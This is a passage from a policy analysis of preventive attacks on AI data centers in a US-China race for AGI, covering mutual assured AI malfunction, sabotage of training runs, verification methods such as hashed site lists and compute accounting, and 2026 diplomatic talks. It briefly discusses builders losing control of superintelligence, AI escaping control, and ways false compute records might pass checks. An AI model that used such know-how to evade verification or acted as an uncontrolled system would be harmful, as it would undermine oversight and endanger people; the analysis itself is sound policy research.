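The first three roughly match the premises above. The fourth covers both armed conflict and the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. That fear raises *L*, and counting the rival's chips would do little to calm it.

Intelligence is not a separate variable in this framework, but targeting knowledge affects the second and third, and early warning affects the first.

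Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that states are more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

In the second finding, the attacker already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it, whereas the usual concern is that a state losing the race will attack the leader. A state with AGI would no longer have to guess how powerful it is, and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper or more precise. The danger might therefore continue after one side has won the race, with the loser's data centers as possible targets. The RAND analysis of preventive action mentioned in the first section also covers this period, when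 a state that has AGI faces challenges to its new dominance.

According to the passages that Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets there first will have a lasting advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up.

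Clark concludes that people who advise governments might make leaders more willing to attack by telling them how powerful AI could become, though he notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them. This problem is separate from monitoring, because leaders can come to believe AI could be that powerful by talking to their own country's AI companies, without learning anything new about the rival.

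### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, largely accepts the four premises but predicts that they will produce restraint, because a state that expects sabotage has little to gain from seeking sole control of superintelligence. The paper says that this form of deterrence, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), already exists and that governments should strengthen it.

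The possible actions range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors are careful to present physical attacks as a last resort. The paper also points out that mutual deterrence, if it works, has the advantage of slowing both sides, whereas in an ordinary race each side tries to slow the other while speeding up itself.

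MAIM treats exposure as stabilizing because nobody can deter a project they can neither see nor reach. Under the proposal, states would therefore keep their projects somewhat vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists what the proposal requires, including data centers in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. States would also need to develop effective sabotage techniques, watch each other's progress, and communicate about what they see. To avoid attacking data centers that only serve consumers, they would need ways to tell a dangerous project from acceptable use. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI will eventually help with this verification.

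In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate over deterring artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see what the companies were doing and stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile.

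In the earlier model's terms, MAIM needs a credible threat of attack and a very high probability of detection. Remote sites and weaker security make attacks easier, but remote sites don't reveal a project's purpose. If governments carried out the simplest parts of the proposal first, they might end up with easy attacks and mediocre detection, a combination that was dangerous in the earlier calculations.

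AI Frontiers doubts that states could see each other's AI programs well enough. In one of its examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. The release surprised senior American policymakers, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years.

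Spies who track a rival's progress could also steal its research. According to AI Frontiers, both sides are likely to respond with secrecy, counterespionage and perhaps disinformation that makes their programs look less advanced than they are. A builder that fears sabotage has a strong reason to take these steps.

AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This warning is less convincing for data centers than for nuclear missiles. Destroying a rival's missiles may prevent it from using them, but destroying its data centers leaves its missiles and most of its saboteurs in place. Striking first would help mainly if the rival were using its AI as a weapon, for instance in cyberattacks.

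### How decisive success would be

The case for the first premise is that an early lead could grow. As Wildeford summarizes the MAIM argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the first country to reach superintelligence could use it to build still more powerful AI and improve its cyber capabilities. Delaney adds that the gap between the two countries is what matters, since reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself make one of them supreme.

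The main argument on the other side comes from Fearon, who doubts in the Perry World House collection that a disarming nuclear strike would work. If such a strike took 2,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be about 14 percent. For a 90 percent chance, each step could fail only about once in 19,000 tries. A superintelligent planner could add backups so that a few failures did not matter, but it still could not rehearse the strike.

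Delaney agrees that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can keep the computers that control nuclear weapons disconnected from outside networks, and he thinks more speculative ways to disable an arsenal would probably leave some of it working, possibly dozens of warheads.

If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, a monitor that keeps its own arsenal has less to fear from the builder's success, and it risks nuclear retaliation if it attacks. But nuclear weapons protect a country mainly against invasion and destruction. They would do less to stop a rival with better AI from dominating world trade or winning over the country's allies.

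The CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI* argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. This may sometimes be unworkable. Mazarr expects many advantages to take years to appear, because scientists have to confirm discoveries and factories have to make products.

A monitor might also fear that the builder would lose control of its own superintelligence, which could be as bad for the monitor as a deliberate attempt at domination. Proof that the builder's intentions were peaceful would not reassure a monitor with this fear. The monitor would want to know whether the builder's safety measures worked, which is harder to observe than anything discussed so far.

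For now, leaders on both sides seem calm. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even so, he thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.

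### How long an attack could delay a program

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in a RAND essay that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. In Mazarr's restatement, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney's review, which draws on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, includes the counterargument that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

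The two views are partly about different goals. A saboteur may need to reach only one site to spoil a training run, but an attacker who wants to keep the builder from starting again elsewhere would have to disable most of the country's computing capacity. If the feared project needs a fifth of that capacity, the attacker has to knock out more than four fifths. By the estimates in the previous section, Huawei's Horinger site has only about 3 percent of the computing capacity available to China, so destroying it would leave the country with about 97 percent.

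Sabotage can also delay a project without destroying any chips. Delaney points out that an attacker who tampered with a model during training, or merely claimed to have done so, might make the builder afraid to use it for military purposes. This could work well against a government that planned to trust its AI with important decisions. But a false claim would be less believable the second time, and the builder might find the damage and retrain the model.

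In Delaney's version of the argument, the second premise is true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Whether six months is long enough depends on how far ahead the builder is. A builder with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead after the attack, but one with a four-month lead would fall two months behind the monitor. The builder would then fear losing, and so have the same reason to attack that the monitor had before.

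The monitor could avoid this by slowing its own program as well. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, the United States would probably escalate, but that a China worried enough to attack might also accept limits on itself. The attack would then lead to a bargain. Both countries would have to verify the limits, and Delaney thinks this verification would be crucial to whether the bargain lasted.

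Sabotage may also become harder over time. *Against racing to AGI* expects that even the most advanced AI will at some point no longer need big data centers. It adds that AI could improve surveillance, which might make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to fire missiles. The paper considers this dangerously unstable, because a state might have to risk nuclear war to uphold deterrence.

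The premises therefore conflict, because the more certain an attacker wants to be of a lasting delay, the less it can count on a limited response. Covert sabotage carries the least risk of war but may cause only a short delay. One action on Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions, a set of nuclear explosions high above the United States, could set American AI back by years by damaging the power grid and all kinds of electronics.

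Mazarr and his colleagues also doubted that an attacker could safely wait until another state was about to build superintelligence. If that state succeeded before it was attacked, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack. The attacker would therefore have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

### How the builder would respond

Delaney gives several reasons to expect that an attack on American AI would escalate. AI data centers are closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended. The US government might have publicly promised to retaliate. American leaders might see giving in as weakness, even if negotiating served the country better.

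However, most American voters do not prioritize a lead in AI, but they would prioritize avoiding a nuclear war if they thought one was likely. China could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate between steps. Early steps would also show that China was serious, which might be necessary because it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little.

Gradual escalation is also an answer to critics who say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for attack. Delaney adds that vague threats can deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The comparison is limited because everyone can see a jet cross a border, while a government may not know whether its AI project has crossed a line known only to its rival's leaders.

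More fundamentally, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace in the Cold War depended on each side always being able to retaliate after a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly prepare to strike first. Mazarr would rather make AI programs hard to destroy and make attackers certain they would face retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the contrast with nuclear deterrence as a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

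(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of working. When the chance is 10 percent, the prize must be worth 910. An arsenal that would survive a first strike therefore makes waiting the better choice.

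The paper claims that nothing similar restrains states in a race to AGI, because a state that waits is not safe. If a rival were first to get an AGI it could control, it would dominate the waiting state so completely that the waiting state could not strike back. If the rival lost control of its AGI, the waiting state would suffer the disaster too.

This reasoning applies after someone has succeeded. A preventive attack comes earlier, when the builder still has all its nuclear weapons, and bombing data centers would not remove them. In the formula, *π* would then stand for the chance that the builder chooses not to retaliate, which the attacker cannot increase with better targeting. Fearon also disputes the claim of complete domination. If he is right, a state that waits keeps its own deterrent, and the contrast with the Cold War largely disappears.

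### One estimate of the odds

Delaney assigns a probability to each step in the MAIM argument, using China as the attacker and the United States as the builder. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it attacks and causes a delay of at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps occur.

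Delaney's estimates also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out such attacks and the United States refuses to back down, though he does not calculate this figure. It does not necessarily contradict the low probability of war in Burdette and Demelash, because Delaney's attacks include cyberattacks, and a government that refuses to back down may simply continue its program in better-protected data centers. His three estimates are personal judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points would increase the chance of MAIM working from 25 percent to 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15 percent.

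Delaney separates whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. The second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Depending on their answers, people who prefer MAIM would keep data centers easy to sabotage, while those who prefer an American lead would protect them. Delaney thinks both groups should support research on verification.

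### The CNAS study and its reception

The August 2026 CNAS study by Jacob Stokes brought the idea of striking data centers to wider attention. It considers the choices Washington and Beijing would face if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting whether AGI will arrive. It covers four phases, from a race neither has won to a world where both have AGI.

Stokes writes that in some circumstances the US government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system. The strikes could come before China has AGI. American agencies would first have to decide which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

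Only one of the study's nine main recommendations, the exercise mentioned in the first section, directly concerns intervening to stop China. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. That would be an alternative to an attack, because the United States would try to catch up instead of holding China back. Theft would also be easier to deny than a missile strike and would leave China's data centers working.

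The Azernews headline about "extreme measures" is not false, but it leaves out how conditional the proposal is. An exercise might even convince officials that strikes would fail or not be worth the consequences. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times condemned the study, but that does not establish what Chinese leaders think.

### Attacks in a war that has already begun

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its war with the United States. The attacks show that a government at war may treat an American company's data centers as military targets.

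The attacks provide much less evidence about preventive action. Iran and the United States were already fighting, so Iran did not have to start a war to stop an American AI program. The data centers were also in small states near Iran that have no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a large site in Texas or Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power. Damage to a few cloud data centers in the Gulf would not show how long it takes to rebuild a leading AI project, which might be able to move its work to other sites.

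Like many of the attacks on nuclear facilities described earlier, the Gulf attacks took place in a war that had started for other reasons. Once a war has begun, an attacker already faces much of the political and military fallout, so hitting a data center may add little to it. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

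A war over Taiwan would therefore make attacks on data centers more likely, even if neither government had been willing to start a war over AI. The monitor could then use what inspectors had learned about a site's weak points, although it might never have been tempted to attack during years of peacetime visits.

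## Monitoring arrangements that reassure more than they expose

An inspection reassures the monitor only briefly, because the builder can give its chips new work the next day, but what inspectors learn about a building's weak points stays useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands. Evaluating any arrangement therefore means asking both how much it raises the monitor's confidence that the builder is complying and how much it would help an attacker, including after the arrangement has broken down.

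The two-period example shows why the second question matters even when detection is good. As before, the power shift is worth 0.5, the investment costs 0.1, and peace requires a detection probability of 0.8. Suppose inspections raise that probability to 0.9 but also reveal enough to cut the cost of an attack from 0.3 to 0.1. While the inspections last, nobody invests or attacks. Then the builder expels the inspectors, and the detection probability falls to 0.7. Monitors now attack innocent builders in about 18 of every 100 such rivalries, compared with about 6 if the inspectors had learned nothing useful to an attacker.

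### Totals, sealed lists and late records

A declared total of the country's AI chips helps the monitor look for missing ones without revealing any site. If the country declares 3 million chips and the monitor has located data centers that hold 2.7 million, the monitor knows it has yet to find 300,000. An attacker could learn little from one total but more from the changes between totals. If the next month's total is 100,000 higher and only one new building has opened, that building probably holds about 100,000 chips. Rounded figures published once a year would reveal less, but the monitor would take longer to notice a fast buildout.

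Cryptography lets a builder disclose more than a total but less than a full list of sites. The builder writes an entry for each site with its location and number of chips, adds a long random number, and runs the entry through a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. The monitor receives only the codes and cannot work backward from them to the entries, and the random numbers keep it from testing guesses. But the builder cannot change an entry later, because the new text would produce a different code.

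The monitor can then pick some codes at random, and the builder has to reveal those entries and let inspectors check them. Suppose 5 of 100 entries understate the number of chips at the site. If the monitor opens 10 entries, it has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If it opens 28, the chance is 81 percent, and the entries for the other 72 sites stay sealed. If just one entry is false, the monitor has only a 28 percent chance of finding it by opening 28.

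Random checks will not find a site that the builder left off the list. But if the monitor independently discovers an unexplained data center, it can ask the builder for the matching entry. An honest builder can show the entry, which reveals only a site the monitor had already found. A builder that left the site out has no entry to show and cannot add one afterward.

Another option is to release information after it has lost most of its value to an attacker. This suits records of when a site trained its models, which might help a saboteur decide when to strike, but not the site's location, which doesn't change. The builder would hand over the codes for these records immediately, so that it could not rewrite the records before releasing them some months later.

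Records must reach the monitor early enough for it to respond. If a forbidden project takes twelve months, each record covers one month, and the monitor needs two months to act, the records can arrive up to nine months late. If better algorithms shorten the project to six months, the longest acceptable delay falls to three months.

### Inspectors who report only a verdict

An international agency or a neutral country could inspect the builder's data centers and tell the monitor only whether the builder is complying. The monitor would learn nothing about cooling plants or network layouts, but it would have to trust the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors catch 95 percent of violations, but the monitor's leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that the builder has bribed or deceived them. Those leaders would then put the chance of detecting a violation at only 76 percent, below the 80 percent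 needed. The monitor could add its own people to the inspection team, but they could learn the details that the arrangement was meant to hide, as happened in Iraq.

A verdict without evidence also gives the monitor's allies nothing to judge for themselves, which is a problem if they are supposed to accept an attack only after proof of a violation. The inspectors could keep their evidence sealed and release it only when they report a violation. Innocent builders would then stay protected unless the inspectors reported them by mistake.

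Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on which questions the inspectors may answer.

A machine could judge compliance instead of a person. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. They demonstrated it but never used it for real inspections. The plutonium's owner had to be sure that the equipment did not reveal the measurements, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green. Any sealed device in an AI data center would have to meet the same two requirements.

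### Proofs about what the chips have done

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, a way to check how a data center uses its chips. The data center keeps a record of everything its chips do. A verifier reruns some of the recorded jobs in a separate data center that both governments trust and checks that the results match. The builder then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

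Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run would need 2 million of them. To hide it, the builder would have to falsify about 28 percent of its records. If all the records cover equal amounts of work, a verifier that reruns just 10 of them, chosen at random, has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false record. The verifier needs to see fewer records when the violation is larger, which makes the method attractive for a builder that wants to keep most of its work private.

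The calculation assumes that the verifier recognizes a false record when it reruns one. Baker and colleagues list detecting false records as an open research problem, because a builder could design code and data to pass a partial check. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both governments trust "a tall order."

Chips can also do some of the checking. Some chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. A monitor could use this area to test a builder's model without getting a copy. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

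Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" mainly to mean protecting models, data and code from theft. A verification method could meet that standard and still help a saboteur, for example by showing when a site is busiest. A saboteur could also exploit the equipment itself. Scher and Thiergart describe one design in which an enclosure destroys the chip inside it if anyone tampers with the enclosure. Someone who found a way to trigger many enclosures at once could ruin a data center without attacking the building. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest that such a device should act only if several parties approve.

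### Reciprocal access and two exchanges of site lists

If each side inspects the other, both learn where the other is weak, and both have something to lose by acting on what they learn. Suppose the monitor would lose 0.3 by attacking and another 0.25 when the builder retaliated by sabotaging the monitor's data centers. The total loss of 0.55 is more than the power shift is worth, so the monitor holds back. If the monitor had little AI of its own and would lose only 0.05 to sabotage, it would attack. Reciprocal access therefore protects best when both sides have about the same amount to lose.

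Rivals have before now told each other where their most sensitive sites are. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of the bases where they kept those missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 extended the exchange to long-range forces, and the two governments agreed not to publish the coordinates. Baker and colleagues use the exchange of nuclear base locations to argue that states could tolerate declaring their data centers.

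But the superpowers could still retaliate after losing the bases on their lists, because submarines at sea were not at any listed site and mobile missiles could leave their bases in a crisis. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site on a list. Out of 100 missile bases, about ten would survive, which is enough to devastate the attacker. With five large data centers, there is a 59 percent chance that none would survive, and any that did could not be used to retaliate.

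However, the United States or China would still have its nuclear weapons after losing its data centers. The comparison with the Cold War is therefore better than it first appears, but it is unclear whether either country would risk a nuclear war over commercial buildings.

India and Pakistan offer a closer comparison, because the lists they exchange cover reactors and enrichment plants, which can't retaliate either. In December 1988, a few years after India considered bombing Pakistan's Kahuta plant, the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in 1991, and every January 1 since 1992, each government has given the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. The two countries fought in 1999 and again in 2025, and neither is known to have attacked the other's nuclear installations.

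This doesn't prove that the agreement restrained them. Both countries had nuclear weapons by the time of those conflicts, and bombing a reactor, unlike bombing a data center, can spread radiation across a border. No inspectors check the lists, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one.

The lists mark certain sites as off limits. Governments could do the same for data centers by adding a list to Mazarr's proposed no-attack pledge. Builders would have a reason to declare their sites, since the pledge would protect only those on the list. But without checks, a builder could shield its most dangerous project by listing it, so a monitor that feared such a project would probably also want to know what was happening at the listed sites.

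### Protecting sites that everyone can find

A builder could also accept that its rivals will find its data centers, but make sure they gain little from this knowledge. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes this as part of a strategy for the United States. The strategy would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. It draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it down.

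Mazarr lists several ways to protect AI infrastructure from attack, including concealment, dispersal, active defense, hardening and redundancy. Concealment conflicts with monitoring, but the other measures can work even if the monitor knows where everything is.

Dispersal helps only if the builder also has spare capacity. Suppose a project needs five equal data centers, and disabling each one costs an attacker 0.05. If the builder has exactly five, the attacker can stop the project by hitting one. If it has fifteen, the attacker has to hit eleven, which costs 0.55, more than the power shift is worth. Tripling the data centers purely for safety would be very expensive, but the extra ones could serve customers until the project needed them. However, inspectors would have three times as many buildings to check.

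Faster repairs might be cheaper. In the repeated example from the section on targeting, an attack was not worthwhile if the builder could try again the next year. A builder that stored enough spare transformers and cooling equipment to recover in time would remove the reason to attack, even if every address were public.

A builder with a well-protected program is harder to deter, which is a serious drawback for anyone who relies on the threat of sabotage to stop a reckless bid for superintelligence. Protection also takes time to build, and a monitor that sees the builder hardening its sites may attack before the work is finished.

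The other half of the Rideout strategy, countering the rival's AI-enabled weapons, partly addresses this problem because it gives a state less to fear from its rival's success. In the example, if countermeasures cut the monitor's loss from 0.5 to 0.25, it would no longer make sense for the monitor to attack, since it would lose 0.3 by doing so. The builder's military gain would also shrink, giving it less reason to invest for that purpose.

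Countermeasures against weapons would be less useful to a monitor that fears the builder will lose control of its AI. Mazarr also proposes preparing society more broadly, through measures such as much better cybersecurity and disaster recovery plans. These might limit the damage from an AI system that escaped control, but it is hard to say whether they would be enough against a superintelligence.

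### When one side has most of the chips

Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which monitoring is mostly one-sided. If one country has most of the world's AI chips, inspectors will spend most of their time in its data centers, even if the rules are the same for every country.

The country that is behind also has a reason to ask for stricter checks. Suppose the leader has 10 million chips, the follower has 2 million, and monitors can count each country's chips to within 5 percent. The leader could then hide 500,000 chips, a quarter of the follower's stock, while the follower could hide only 100,000, or 1 percent of the leader's. To keep either country from hiding more than 100,000, monitors would have to count the leader's chips to within 1 percent. They would need more access in the leader's country, and so would learn more that could help an attacker.

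The follower therefore gains the most information. It also has less to lose if the two sides sabotage each other's data centers, so reciprocal access protects the leader less than it protects the follower. The leader still benefits if its openness calms a rival that would otherwise attack out of fear. It benefits more if the agreement also freezes the number of chips on each side, which preserves its lead.

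The country that is behind would be reluctant to sign a freeze because it would stay behind, as the Soviet Union would have under the missile freeze proposed in 1964. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

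The leader might prefer no agreement at all. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation may not be necessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. The US government could then control the most advanced AI development through domestic regulation. This would be the worst outcome for a follower that feared the leader, because the follower would lack the chips and have no assurance about how the leader was using them.

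The leader could give the follower access to more chips in return for monitoring how they are used. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, Washington might not need to ban sales to whole countries. But China may not want this trade very much. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

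### What the US-China talks had produced by December 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing have mostly concerned accidents and misuse. None of the results the two governments had announced by December would require either country to declare its AI chips or admit inspectors.

When American officials raised the risk of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to people who attended. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports that they began exploring new talks in 2026 after Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

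On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two countries held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

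When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the United States a few days later, both governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He adds that whether the channel lasts would depend on how they protect sensitive information. A report on how an AI agent broke into a network, for example, might also show how to break into similar ones.

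A working communication channel could help resolve some false alarms. If the monitor noticed that the builder's companies had stopped releasing models, it could ask whether there had been an accident. But it could not check the answer, and a builder with a secret program would also have a reason to claim there had been one.

In early November, Bessent said the next dialogue would cover the alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave the dialogue's date as November 27.

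President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verifying compliance would be much harder than counting chips, because a monitor would have to look inside the other side's military command systems.

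By December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report.
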